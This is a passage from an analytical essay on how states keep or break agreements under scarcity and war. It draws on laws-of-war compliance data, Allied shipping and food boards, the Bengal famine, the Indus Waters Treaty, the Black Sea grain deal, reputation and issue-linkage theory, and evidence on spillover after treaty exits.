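Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, looked for general patterns in twentieth-century wars and concluded that the laws of war work mainly through reciprocity. His later manuscript, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), describes the evidence more fully. The data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of states that fought each other, Morrow and Hyeran Jo graded how each treated the other on nine issues, such as prisoners, civilians, gas and conduct at sea. Full compliance meant no known violations, while noncompliance meant major violations so frequent that the rule had almost no effect.

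Of the 947 cases graded on real evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high compliance, 21 per cent low compliance and 6 per cent noncompliance. Enemies tended to comply to a similar degree. They had the same grade in more than half the cases, and grades no more than one step apart in over 90 per cent.

When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, each matched the other's violations more closely, by between 28 and 162 per cent depending on the comparison. Full compliance also became somewhat more likely, presumably because each side could expect the other to respond to any breach. Democracies that had ratified complied better than those that had not, but ratification alone made little difference to how other governments behaved.

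The issue an agreement covered mattered at least as much. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons, followed by ceasefires, conduct at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners and, last, civilians. This ranking closely follows how much harm a person can do without orders. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot someone who is trying to surrender, whereas a soldier can use gas only if a commander supplies it.

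Reciprocity is fragile when soldiers can break an agreement without orders. Suppose an army forbids killing prisoners, and each of 1,000 soldiers has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one in a given month. The chance that nobody does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In most months, then, the enemy will learn of at least one killing and have to guess whether someone ordered it. If it retaliates every time, both sides will soon be killing prisoners even though neither government wanted to. Gas attacks are less ambiguous because they require a decision higher up the chain of command.

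In the Second World War, about 4 per cent of captured Western soldiers died in German camps, compared with 57 per cent of captured Soviet soldiers, according to *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's 2014 book. Morrow argues that the rates differed because Germany and the Western powers had both ratified the prisoner convention and expected each other to honour it, while the Soviet Union had not ratified it. Ratification can explain only part of the difference. The convention did not bind Germany towards a country that had not joined, but customary international law still protected Soviet prisoners, as the Nuremberg judges later recognised. The Nazi leadership also regarded the eastern war as one of racial extermination, and would probably have starved Soviet prisoners even if the Soviet Union had ratified the convention.

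The theory most needs evidence of how each side responded to the other's violations, but the grades cover each state's conduct over a whole war. Morrow and Jo also dated each side's first violation where they could, but they could not trace the full sequence of violations and replies because armies conceal many of their atrocities. Two armies may both behave badly because the war is brutal, not because they are responding to each other, and more intense wars did have worse records. Morrow used a statistical method meant to separate one side's influence on the other from such common causes. The link between the two sides' conduct remained, though their responses were far from tit for tat. He also searched for states that held back while their enemy committed frequent major violations. Most of them could not retaliate. A state seemed to have chosen restraint in only seven cases, all concerning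 the wounded.

Posner argues more bluntly in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* that governments obey these laws when the enemy's retaliation would hurt them more than cheating would help. If so, the laws hold for the same reason that the two trading states in the earlier model kept exports open in normal years. By the same reasoning, the laws should fail when one side would be better off with no rule at all, as Germany's submarine command believed it would be.

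### How allies shared ships and food

Wartime allies also face shortages, and in both world wars they set up joint bodies to divide what they had. In April 1917, submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping, much faster than the Allies could replace it. Britain, France and Italy all depended on imported food, and Britain controlled most of the ships. Late that year, the three countries and the United States agreed to form the Allied Maritime Transport Council, which began work in early 1918.

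The council could not order any government to give up a ship. It worked through committees of officials from the national ministries, one for each main commodity. Each committee added up the countries' import requests and cut the total to a joint programme. The council's executive, under the British official Arthur Salter, compared all the programmes with the available shipping space. When they did not fit, it sent them back for further cuts and looked for shorter routes. Early in 1918, for instance, Italy was desperately short of coal, which normally came by sea from Britain. France sent coal overland from its southern mines, and Britain replaced it by shipping coal across the Channel, a much shorter voyage that needed far fewer ships.

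This worked partly because the figures were open to everyone. A French official who exaggerated his country's need for wheat had to defend the figure in front of British and Italian colleagues who knew the trade. The ministers on the council could also commit their governments, so its recommendations seldom came as a surprise at home. Britain also had a reason to share, since a French or Italian collapse might have lost it the war.

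That reason disappeared when the war ended in November 1918. The British and French hoped to keep the joint arrangements going to feed and rebuild Europe. Days before the armistice, Herbert Hoover, the American food administrator, made clear that the United States would not accept anything resembling Allied control over its resources in peacetime. The council's work passed to a new economic body at the Paris peace conference early in 1919, and the joint control of shipping soon ended. Cooperation ended because the United States, which had the most to share, no longer needed the others, not because any member had hoarded supplies.

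Britain and the United States revived the idea in June 1942 with the Combined Food Board, which Canada joined the following year. The board was based in Washington and, like its predecessor, could only make recommendations. Its committees estimated supply and demand for scarce foods such as fats, sugar, meat and rice, proposed a share for each claimant, and divided foreign purchasing among the partners so that they would not bid against each other. The members followed most of its advice while the war lasted.

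The board ended in the summer of 1946, but for a different reason. After the Allied victory, liberated Europe and much of Asia also needed food from the shared supply, and they objected to three governments deciding how much they could eat. The International Emergency Food Council, with about twenty members, took over the allocations and continued them into the late 1940s. Sharing became harder once the fighting stopped. The United States ended most food rationing in November 1945, only months before a world grain shortage in which it had to ask its citizens to eat less bread. But the system for allocating food continued after the common enemy was defeated, unlike the shipping council.

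### Bengal in 1943

These boards' record looks much weaker when Bengal is considered. A famine there killed roughly two to three million people in 1943 and 1944. Bengal was part of British India and on the Allied side, but it had no seat on the Combined Food Board, where Britain represented it.

Japan's conquest of Burma in early 1942 cut off India's main source of imported rice. The provinces of British India had their own ministries, which controlled food and were held responsible for local prices. They reacted much as exporting countries did in 2008. Punjab restricted wheat exports in January 1942, Madras banned rice exports in June, and Bengal, Bihar and Orissa followed in July. A British judge who helped run food policy in the region later recalled that every district in eastern India had become a "food republic".

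The harvest at the end of 1942 was poor after a cyclone and crop disease, and the government had removed boats and rice from the coast to keep them from the Japanese. The size of the shortage is disputed. The economist Amartya Sen calculated that Bengal had only about 5 per cent less rice in 1943 than its average for the previous five years, and argued that wartime inflation had priced rural labourers out of the market. His critics think the harvest figures he used were too high. On either view, the barriers made the famine worse because they kept grain in provinces where people could still afford to eat.

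In May 1943 the central government ordered free trade across the eastern provinces. Prices in Bihar and Orissa rose sharply as Bengali merchants bought what they could, local officials obstructed the trade, and the government abandoned the policy within about three months. The episode shows how hard it is to reopen borders during a shortage, even when the provinces share a central government and an enemy army is nearby. Opening them before prices diverged would have hurt the neighbouring provinces far less.

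The other way to relieve Bengal was to ship in grain. In the summer of 1943 the government of India asked London for 500,000 tons of wheat. On 4 August the War Cabinet offered about 100,000 tons of barley from Iraq and up to 50,000 tons of Australian wheat. It later turned down a Canadian offer of wheat because the voyage would take too long. In 1944 Churchill asked for American ships, but President Roosevelt refused on military grounds. Larger shipments arrived in 1944, when disease was killing people weakened by hunger.

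Historians disagree about how much choice the War Cabinet had. Madhusree Mukerjee argues in *Churchill's Secret War* that Britain was building up far more food than it needed and could have spared the ships. Churchill's defenders point to the losses in the Atlantic, the landings in Italy and the Japanese threat to shipping in the Bay of Bengal. Both sides can agree that Britain put other claims from within the alliance ahead of Bengal's. In 1918, Britain had provided ships to France and Italy because it needed both countries to keep fighting. The starvation in Bengal did not threaten the war effort enough for Britain to divert ships, and Bengal's peasants had no government of their own that could withhold anything in return.

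### The Indus treaty

India and Pakistan have been rivals since they became independent in 1947, and they share the Indus and its tributaries. In April 1948 the Indian province of East Punjab shut off canals that watered Pakistani farms, and reopened them only after talks. The World Bank took most of a decade to broker a permanent settlement, the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960. The treaty gives India the three eastern rivers and Pakistan the three western ones, which carry about 80 per cent of the water. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers within strict limits.

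That design leaves little to negotiate in a bad year. Each side appoints a commissioner, and the two exchange data and inspect each other's works. Disputes go first to the commissioners, then to a neutral expert or a court of arbitration. India agreed to pay £62 million in instalments towards new canals in Pakistan, and kept paying during the 1965 war. The treaty also survived the wars of 1971 and 1999.

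On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and the next day put the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". It stopped the routine exchange of data and the commissioners' meetings, but passed on some flood warnings through diplomats that summer. India has too little storage on the western rivers to stop their flow, but it can change the timing, and new works would give it more control.

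India has not softened its position since. In June 2026 its foreign ministry repeated that the treaty would stay suspended until Pakistan completely stopped cross-border terrorism, according to IANS's *Indus Water Treaty Suspended Over Pakistan Terrorism* (2026). The ministry also defended two projects that Pakistan had criticised: flushing silt from the Salal dam, and a tunnel from the Chenab to the Beas. The treaty gives the Chenab to Pakistan and the Beas to India. On 31 August a tribunal in The Hague ruled that the treaty was fully in force and told India to curb work on two hydroelectric projects in Kashmir, CNA's *Tribunal says India cannot withdraw from water treaty with Pakistan* (2026) reports. India rejected the unanimous ruling, according to Sam's *India Rejects Hague Arbitration Award, Insists Indus Waters Treaty Remains Suspended*. A separate neutral expert is due to rule on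 India's projects by July 2027, according to Geo News' *The Hague court orders India to uphold Indus Water Treaty with Pakistan* (2026). India's terms had not changed by 10 October, Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) reports.

The Indus Waters Treaty has no clause for temporary suspension, and only a new treaty between India and Pakistan can end it, but India declared a suspension anyway. Rosendorff and Milner's argument about escape clauses implies that an agreement without one will run into this kind of trouble. The suspension was also deliberate *issue linkage*, because India made cooperation on water conditional on Pakistan's conduct in security. Water shortage was at most a secondary motive, although India had been asking since 2023 to renegotiate the treaty, partly because of its growing population and its need for clean power. A security dispute therefore damaged a resource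 agreement, whereas the worry about hoarding is that scarcity will damage cooperation on other issues. The case still shows that a state can break a long-lived agreement over a grievance from a different issue area.

### Counting events on shared rivers

Looking beyond the Indus, Shira Yoffe, Aaron Wolf and Mark Giordano (2003), in *Conflict and Cooperation over International Freshwater Resources*, collected reports of dealings between states over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999. They rated each event from −7, a formal war over water, to +7, the voluntary union of two countries. Of 1,831 events, 1,228 were cooperative, 507 were hostile and 96 were neutral. None was a formal war over water. Only 37 involved violence, 30 of them between Israel and its neighbours, while states signed 157 water treaties over the same years.

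Researchers found that relations between states were not much more hostile in dry river basins, or in basins with little water per person, than in others. Hostility was more likely where something changed quickly and no institution existed to handle it, as when an upstream state began building a large dam without a treaty, or when an empire broke up and several countries came to share a river that had belonged to one. This suggests that a sudden shortage is more worrying than a chronic one, particularly where states have no agreed way to respond.

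These counts are reassuring mainly about the risk of war. A minister's friendly speech and an important treaty each count as one cooperative event, although they rank differently on the scale. Neighbours on a river also have to keep talking because neither can move away, whereas a state that went without vaccines can, at least in principle, turn to other suppliers. The data end in 1999, long before India suspended the Indus treaty.

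### Grain through a war zone

The Black Sea deal that reopened some of Ukraine's ports in 2022 is a rare agreement between two states at war with each other. Russia and Ukraine would not sign the same document, so on 22 July each signed a matching one with Turkey and the United Nations. Ships could sail to and from three Ukrainian ports along an agreed route, and inspectors from all four parties checked them for weapons near Istanbul. In return, the UN promised to help Russia export food and fertiliser, which Western sanctions did not ban but which banks and insurers were reluctant to handle.

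Russian missiles hit the port of Odesa the day after the Black Sea grain deal was signed in July 2022, but the deal went ahead. At the end of October, Russia suspended its participation after drones attacked its fleet in Crimea. The other parties kept the ships moving, and Russia returned within four days, after finding that its withdrawal had not stopped the trade. The deal carried nearly 33 million tonnes of food in a little under a year.

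Russia let the Black Sea Grain Initiative lapse on 17 July 2023. It complained that it had not received the benefits it was promised, since its agricultural bank was still excluded from the SWIFT payments network and an ammonia pipeline had never reopened. The complaint had some substance, but Russia was exporting record amounts of wheat by then, so the deal had become less valuable to it. Inspections had also slowed for months before Russia left, and Ukraine blamed Russian inspectors. If so, Russia was already weakening an agreement from which it no longer gained much.

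After withdrawing from the grain agreement, Russia bombed Ukraine's grain ports. Ukraine pushed the Russian fleet back with missiles and sea drones, warned that ships bound for Russian ports might be targets, and struck near the Russian port of Novorossiysk in August. It then opened a route along the western shore, and by early 2024 its sea exports were close to their pre-war level. Military force and the threat of retaliation had replaced much of what the agreement provided, but with more damage to ports and higher insurance costs.

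### What the survivors had in common

Four features recur in these histories: gains for both sides, the ability to retaliate in kind, breaches that are easy to see, and a common enemy.

| Arrangement | Did both sides gain? | Could the injured side retaliate in kind? | Were breaches easy to see? | Common enemy? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gas, Britain and Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Held throughout the war |
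| Submarine rules | Mostly Britain | Hardly | Yes | No | Failed within weeks |
| Limits on bombing cities | At first | Yes | Yes, but not the intent | No | Failed within a year |
| Allied shipping council | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Held until victory |
| Combined Food Board | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Held, then a larger body replaced it |
| Grain trade between Indian provinces | Not those with a surplus | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Failed within months |
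| Indus treaty | Yes | No, Pakistan is downstream | Yes | No | Held for nearly 65 years, then suspended |
| Black Sea grain deal | Less and less for Russia | Partly | Yes | No | Held for almost a year |

Mutual gain fits the outcomes best. The ability to retaliate fits less well, since it did not save the limits on bombing, and the Indus treaty lasted for decades without it. A common enemy kept the shipping council together but did not help Bengal. Breaches were visible in every row, so the table cannot show whether visibility matters. Morrow's findings suggest it does, since states complied least where individual soldiers could break the rules and nobody could tell who had ordered what. By that reasoning, a ban on a weapon that only a government can release has better prospects than rules for a pathogen that any of several hundred laboratories could make. Nuclear arms control has also survived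 hostility, but it depends on inspectors as well.

These cases fit the mutual-gain explanation too neatly to trust completely, because it is easy to decide afterwards that both sides must have gained from an agreement that lasted. The cases are also famous ones, and a different selection would give a different table. In 1940 and 1941, for example, the Soviet Union sent Germany grain and oil in exchange for machinery. Both sides wanted the goods, either could stop deliveries, and any lapse would have been obvious. Germany still invaded, because Hitler had decided to take the grain and oil by force, and Soviet trains were crossing the border until hours before the attack. Morrow's sample is more reliable, because he chose which wars to include before grading anyone's conduct, and compliance was low or absent in 27 per cent of his cases.

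## How could a breach in one area damage cooperation in another?

A breach in one area can spread to another or stay where it began. India suspended its water treaty with Pakistan over an attack in Kashmir, whereas Britain and Germany kept their promise not to use poison gas against each other after the rules on submarines and bombing had collapsed. A breach could spread by at least six routes, which differ in who stops cooperating, on what and for how long.

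Suppose country A bans exports of diesel that it had promised to country B. A, B and a third country, C, also exchange data on disease outbreaks, but C buys no diesel from A.

| Route | Who cooperates less | On what | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reputation | B and C, with A | Everything | Until A rebuilds its record |
| Reputation confined to an issue area | B and C, with A | Fuel, and promises exposed to similar pressures | Until A rebuilds its record there |
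| Damaged relations | B, with A | Potentially anything, especially after a costly breach | As long as the resentment lasts |
| Deliberate retaliation | B and any allies it can persuade, with A | Whatever hurts A most | Until A gives way or B gives up |
| Holding a shared goal hostage | B, with A | Whatever A most wants from B | Until B gets its diesel or drops the demand |
| Loss of money and attention | Any state the shortage hits, with everyone | Whatever needs the same officials or budget | Until the emergency passes and budgets recover |

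C's behaviour is especially informative because C knows about the ban but has lost nothing. If C also becomes wary of A, reputation is the likely reason. If only B becomes wary, the cause is more likely resentment, retaliation or bargaining. If B also stops sending outbreak data to C, which did B no harm, B's officials are probably just overwhelmed.

### One reputation or several?

A state's *reputation* is what others expect of it based on its past conduct. Many scholars of international law used to assume that each state had a single reputation, so that breaking any promise would make all its other promises less believable. *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) points out that states keep some kinds of agreement much more reliably than others, and that their partners would be irrational to ignore this. The United States was behind on its United Nations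 dues at the time but had paid its NATO bills, and officials at each organisation planned according to its record of paying them. The United States and its European allies also fought together against Yugoslavia while quarrelling over the banana trade.

Downs and Jones argue that the burden of keeping a promise varies. A recession, for example, might make it harder for a state to repay its loans without affecting its compliance with a pesticide agreement. On their account, a breach should lower other states' confidence that the state will keep another agreement only if similar pressures affect both agreements and the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke.

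By this reasoning, B and C can infer from A's diesel ban that A may also keep medicines for its own citizens in a pandemic, because the domestic pressure would be similar. They can infer little about whether A will report an outbreak, since A's reason for hiding one would be to avoid travel bans and embarrassment. The condition about value also means that a breach against a small country mainly alarms other small countries, because large countries can assume that A values its relationships with them more. If so, keeping vaccines from poor countries would do little damage to the reputation for reliability that nuclear agreements between great powers depend on.

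Under this theory, hoarding could still damage cooperation in other areas. Downs and Jones expect breaches of trade and security agreements to have wider effects than breaches of environmental or human rights agreements, because recessions and security crises put pressure on many commitments at once.

Two other legal scholars, Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, used the idea of multiple reputations to question whether reputation does much to sustain multilateral treaties. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, answered that separate reputations make reputation matter more in some areas and less in others. Suppose observers judge a state on its last 20 decisions, five of them about trade, and the state has just broken a promise for the first time, in trade. Its overall record falls from 100 to 95 per cent, but its trade record falls from 100 to 80 per cent. If observers judge each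 area separately, a state that wants more trade deals therefore has a stronger reason to keep its trade promises, but it has less reason to keep its environmental promises if it has little interest in environmental agreements.

This is a good defence of reputation as a reason to comply, but it does not support the worry about spillover. The more others separate a state's reputations in different areas, the less a broken trade promise damages its reputation elsewhere. Guzman himself thought complete separation implausible, and in his later book he compared the effect of a breach to ripples on a lake, which weaken with distance.

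Guzman also argued that a breach everyone expected does no harm to reputation, because it reveals nothing new. Suppose observers believe that A will keep a promise unless breaking it gains A more than 5 points. If a severe shortage raises the gain to 6, they expect a ban and think no less of A for it. A ban that gains A only 3 points would surprise them and lower their opinion. Hoarding during a severe shortage should therefore do less damage than hoarding when supplies are ample. This would help to explain why Australia responded mildly when Italy blocked vaccine doses meant for it.

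Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. *The limits of reputation on compliance* (Brewster, 2009) gives the example of a newly elected Green government that breaks a trade agreement because the agreement restricts environmental rules. Other states might then expect the government to keep environmental treaties more faithfully than its predecessor did, because the breach reveals a change of aims rather than a general disregard for promises.

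How long the damage lasts may depend on whom other governments blame. Brewster's example is the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay, which many commentators thought had damaged the United States' reputation. If other governments blamed that administration, a successor with different views could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed American voters for tolerating such policies, repair would take several elections. If they blamed the president's wide powers in wartime, repair might take a constitutional change or a long record of restraint.

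Brewster's strongest criticism is that reputation theory can explain almost any outcome. When the United States raised steel tariffs in 2002 in breach of its trade commitments, other states could have concluded that it disregarded all agreements, or only those affecting politically sensitive industries. Either conclusion would fit the theory. To test the theory on hoarding, researchers would have to specify in advance which agreements an export ban should affect and which it should not.

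### Anger, retaliation and need

Reputation affects cooperation through B's predictions, but B may also cooperate less because it is angry. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, explains that scholars disagree about whether leaving a treaty harms a state's cooperation with others. Everyone can see a state leave, so if only reputation mattered, remaining members and outsiders would react alike. Schmidt argues that members react more strongly because the state has broken a commitment to them, and because they have to defend the treaty in public and bear the burden of the exit. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, Iran's president said the withdrawal had destroyed mutual trust. Australia's prime minister, whose country was not a party, expressed regret but noted that President Trump had long promised to withdraw.

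Schmidt expects the damage to spread furthest from security and economic agreements, where an exit directly hurts the other members, and from exits that attract wide publicity. A wartime fuel ban fits both conditions. Treaty exits can cause resentment even though they are usually lawful, so hoarding could too, since most of it is also lawful. But Schmidt's argument applies less clearly to a country that loses supplies it was never promised, because no commitment to it was broken.

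Deliberate retaliation can look like a loss of trust, but Downs and Jones suggest a way to tell them apart. A state that doubts its partner protects itself where another breach would hurt it most, while a state that wants to punish its partner acts where the partner would suffer most. The Philippines aimed to grow all its own rice after 2008, which looks like self-protection. Ecuador retaliated against the European Union's restrictions on bananas. It won permission from the World Trade Organization to ignore its obligations on European intellectual property, according to Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*.

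Retaliation also tends to be selective. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry to the WTO over China's human rights record, but it did not threaten to exclude China from environmental or arms agreements. Brewster explains that a government would avoid such threats because expelling a country from a climate agreement would harm the climate more than the original breach did. The same reasoning applies to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A sensible government should therefore spare most agreements on catastrophic risks when it retaliates, since it needs the offender to stay in them.

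A needy state, by contrast, has an incentive to withhold what the stronger state most wants, because that gives it the most leverage, as in Eyal's account of blackmail over shared goals. For a country with no fuel, vaccines or large market, that may well be virus samples, which Indonesia withheld partly because it feared going without vaccines. This kind of hostage-taking is therefore the most likely way for a shortage to damage cooperation on a catastrophic risk. It should also be the easiest to reverse, because the needy state has terms on which it would cooperate and wants the other side to meet them.

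### Two agreements and one shortage

The earlier trade game can show how a link between agreements might prevent a breach or spread it. Suppose A and B have one agreement on fuel and another on reporting outbreaks, and each side gets 2 points a year from each agreement if they keep it. A fuel shortage raises A's one-off gain from breaking the fuel agreement to 6. It is a normal year for the outbreak agreement, so A would gain only 2 by breaking it.

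If the agreements are separate, A loses 2δ/(1 − δ) in future benefits by breaking one, or about 4.67 when the discount factor δ is 0.7. A therefore breaks the fuel agreement, because it gains 6 by doing so, and keeps the outbreak agreement, because it would gain only 2 by breaking it.

Now suppose that a breach of either agreement ends both. If A bans diesel exports, it will lose the outbreak agreement anyway, so it may as well break that too and gain 6 + 2 = 8. The future loss is now 4δ/(1 − δ), or about 9.33, which is more than 8, so A keeps both agreements. This works because the future loss from ending the outbreak agreement exceeds the gain from breaking it by 2.67, which more than covers the fuel agreement's shortfall of 1.33.

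At δ = 0.6, however, the same link destroys an agreement that would have survived alone. The future loss from breaking both is 6, which is less than the gain of 8, so A breaks both. Without the link, A would have kept the outbreak agreement, because the future loss of 3 from breaking it would have exceeded the gain of 2. The link prevents a breach only if 4δ/(1 − δ) is at least 8, so δ must be at least two thirds.

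| Value of δ | Separate agreements | Linked agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both fail | Both fail |
| From 0.5 to just under 0.67 | Fuel fails, outbreak reporting survives | Both fail |
| From 0.67 to just under 0.75 | Fuel fails, outbreak reporting survives | Both survive |
| 0.75 or more | Both survive | Both survive |

Economists first worked out this pooling of incentives for companies. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) studied when firms that meet in several markets find it easier to keep prices high. If the markets are unrelated, such firms can always collude at least as well as they could in each market separately, because they can ignore the link when it would hurt them. Likewise, at δ = 0.6, countries A and B could let the fuel agreement lapse and keep reporting outbreaks. The outbreak agreement fails only if they apply a rigid rule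 to a shortage they had not planned for.

Linking also works badly when one emergency strains both agreements. If a pandemic raised the gain from breaking each of them to 6, the total gain would be 12 and the threshold would be 0.75, the same as for either agreement alone, because neither would have spare deterrence to support the other. Downs and Jones describe the reverse pattern for reputation, which they expect to spread mainly between agreements exposed to the same pressures.

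The game also assumes that B would carry out its threat. But B would lose 2 points a year too if the outbreak agreement ended, so it might prefer to forgive A. Downs and Jones describe a group of oil producers that agree to punish overproduction by ending their pact forever. One member overproduces to pay for suppressing a rebellion, and the others carry out the threat. Later, its president argues that her country has already lost more than it gained, that the punishment is hurting everyone, and that they should all restrict output again. If A expects such an appeal to succeed, the threat deters it less. But the damage is also less likely to last, because both sides gain from repairing it.

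### Linking agreements or keeping them apart

Linking issues can allow cooperation in one area to support cooperation in another that would otherwise fail. *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation* (McGinnis, 1986) shows this for two parties facing several repeated dilemmas at once. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann, 1997) extends the idea to punishment by third parties and to links between domestic and international politics. If a government has strong reasons to keep its promises at home but weak ones abroad, linking the two can make its foreign promises more believable. But a breach at home can then bring down cooperation abroad, and vice versa. *Linkage Politics* therefore also sets out conditions in which governments do better to separate the issues.

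Limão doubts that linking unrelated issues improves cooperation in both. In the two-area game, each country could only keep or break the outbreak agreement, so the threat of retaliation was stronger than needed to protect it. In Limão's model, governments choose how much to cooperate, and impatient governments may already be cooperating in each area as much as the threat of retaliation allows. If so, using some of that threat to protect another agreement leaves less for the original one. Linking tariffs on cars to rules on whaling, for example, could strengthen the whaling rules but raise the tariffs. Cooperation in both areas can improve if the policies reinforce each other, as a tariff and a pollution tax on the same product sometimes do. For this to happen, the pollution must also cross borders, governments must care enough about it, and industries competing with imports must lack political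 power.

The effect of linking also depends on how much each agreement is worth without the other. A preprint, *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, finds that linking helps more when the issues are *substitutes*, meaning success on one partly makes up for failure on the other. Losing both is then worse than the sum of the two separate losses. If losing both agreements in the game meant losing 5 points a year instead of 4, the linked threshold would fall from 0.67 to about 0.62. When success on one issue makes success on the other more valuable, linking can weaken cooperation.

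With many countries, the choice of rule also affects who joins. Conconi (2001), in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, compares a rule that countries must cooperate on both trade and the environment or neither with a rule that bans sanctions in one area over conduct in the other. Requiring both tends to help when the environmental stakes are small compared with the gains from trade. When environmental compliance is expensive, a country may prefer to stay out of both. Banning sanctions across areas removes a punishment, but it can also discourage countries from leaving by making partial agreements harder to sustain. A country has less reason to leave and benefit from the others' pollution cuts if its exit would lead them to abandon those cuts. Conconi concludes that no rule is best in general.

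Even a well-chosen link between issues may depend on what each government expects the others to do. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find that tying trade to a global public good such as climate protection creates, at best, a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what the others choose.

Those who want to keep issues separate fear that linking them gives governments more to quarrel about and more excuses. Limão quotes the economist Kym Anderson's warning that domestic producers use environmental and labour arguments to justify import restrictions, which can lead to disputes that undermine the trading system. WTO disputes involving non-trade issues tripled between 1994 and 1999 compared with the previous four years. Most of the increase concerned intellectual property, so it may reflect the newness of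 the WTO's rules in that area more than any harm from linking.

Catastrophic risks call for further caution about linking because governments may value an agreement at far less than it is worth to the world. Suppose the fuel agreement is worth 4 points a year to A and B together, while the outbreak agreement is worth 40 to everyone on Earth, but A and B count only their own 2 points each. If δ is 0.7, linking saves the fuel agreement's 4 points, and if δ is 0.6, it loses the outbreak agreement's 40. Linking is then worth the risk only if the chance that δ is 0.7 exceeds 40/44, or about 91 per cent, and few negotiators could be that sure of how patient another government will be in its next emergency.

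A one-way link would avoid much of this risk. A breach of the outbreak agreement would end both agreements, but a breach of the fuel agreement would end only that agreement, so a fuel shortage could not stop outbreak reporting. A government that hid an outbreak would still risk losing its fuel supply. At δ = 0.7, a gain of 6 from concealment would break the outbreak agreement if it stood alone, but not if it were linked to the fuel agreement. However, at δ = 0.6 the link would cause the fuel agreement to fail too.

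Links of roughly this kind already exist. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer includes the threat of trade restrictions for non-compliance, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets members restrict trade to meet their United Nations obligations on peace and security. But such links work only if countries use trade restrictions to support cooperation in other areas and don't withhold that cooperation over trade disputes. An importer that has lost its diesel supply may still withhold outbreak data, even if the treaty forbids it.

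### When one event causes both

A war or a change of government can cause both hoarding and the breakdown of cooperation in another area. The war with Iran in 2026 led governments to restrict fuel exports, but it could also have disrupted talks between them even if none had restricted exports. A new nationalist government might ban grain exports and leave a climate treaty in the same month, without either decision causing the other. Schmidt calls this the "byproduct" account, in which both follow from a change in politics or power.

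Simple comparisons can mislead when bad relations make both hoarding and the collapse of other agreements more likely. Imagine 1,000 pairs of countries, of which 200 are on bad terms and 800 on good terms. Among those on bad terms, 80 per cent have a hoarding episode and 50 per cent have a collapse of an agreement on another subject. Among those on good terms, the figures are 10 and 5 per cent. Suppose also that hoarding has no effect on other agreements. Of the 240 pairs with hoarding, 84 would have a collapse, or 35 per cent. Of the 760 pairs without hoarding, 56 would, or about 7 per cent. Hoarding would appear to make a collapse nearly five times as likely, even though it has no effect in this example.

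A common cause can also hide real spillover. Brewster's Green government might honour environmental treaties more faithfully while its breach of a trade agreement makes other governments less willing to sign new agreements with it. A researcher who counted only the total number of agreements might see no change.

Timing can help separate these explanations. States usually leave treaties after threats and failed negotiations, so if the quarrel rather than the exit damages cooperation, the decline should start before the exit. Schmidt checks this by pretending that each exit happened two years earlier and looking for an effect then. This test is less helpful for a surprise war, which can disrupt fuel supplies and diplomacy in the same week.

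Comparing injured countries with similar bystanders can help there, but exporters often choose whom to injure. When Thailand banned fuel exports in March 2026, it exempted limited shipments to five countries in the region. If those five later cooperated with Thailand more than other importers did, the fuel might be the reason, or Thailand might have exempted countries it already had good relations with. It would be fairer to compare importers whose ships left port just before a ban with importers whose ships were due to load just after it, since politics has little to do with which cargo was ready first. But a single lost cargo may be too small a grievance to affect any later treaty.

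## What do treaty records and experiments show about spillover?

Treaty records provide the best evidence that a breach in one area can reduce cooperation in another. For years after a state leaves a treaty, the remaining members join slightly fewer other treaties with it, while countries outside the treaty behave much as before. Surveys and laboratory games also show some spillover. None of this research concerns export bans, so applying it to hoarding requires some caution.

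### After a state leaves a treaty

Schmidt studied 2,579 multilateral treaties from the United Nations' public register, covering 1945 to 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times, but there were only 572 cases of a state leaving while other members stayed. Because one exit often prompts more, he focused on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave.

He then counted how many treaties every other country joined each year that the leaving state already belonged to. Canada, for instance, ratified four treaties in 1975 that the United States had already ratified, so its score towards the United States that year was four. The measure captures the other country's decisions, since the leaving state had already joined those treaties.

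A fall in that score after an exit would not by itself show that the exit caused it, because countries might be joining fewer treaties of every kind. Schmidt therefore used *difference-in-differences*, comparing members of the abandoned treaty with non-members before and after the exit. In his example, one state leaves a treaty it shares with two others, while four more countries are outside that treaty.

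| Treaties joined with the leaving state, per country | Before exit | After exit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members of the abandoned treaty | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Four non-members | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Change attributed to the exit | | | −0.5 |

The non-members' fall of 0.5 is taken as what would have happened to the members anyway, so the members' extra fall of 0.5 is the estimated effect. This comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Schmidt therefore compared each real member with up to five non-members that had been similar over the previous four years in national power, democracy, trade and treaty-making with the leaving state, and several other respects.

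When a state left a treaty, the remaining members joined 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with it over the seven years that began with the exit. The gap was 5.3 per cent one year after the exit and 9.8 per cent after four. States outside the treaty showed no statistically significant change. The average treaty had about 25 members, and before the exit each joined 2.1 treaties a year with the state that later left. At that rate, they would have made 368 ratifications in seven years, and the estimate implies about 29 fewer.

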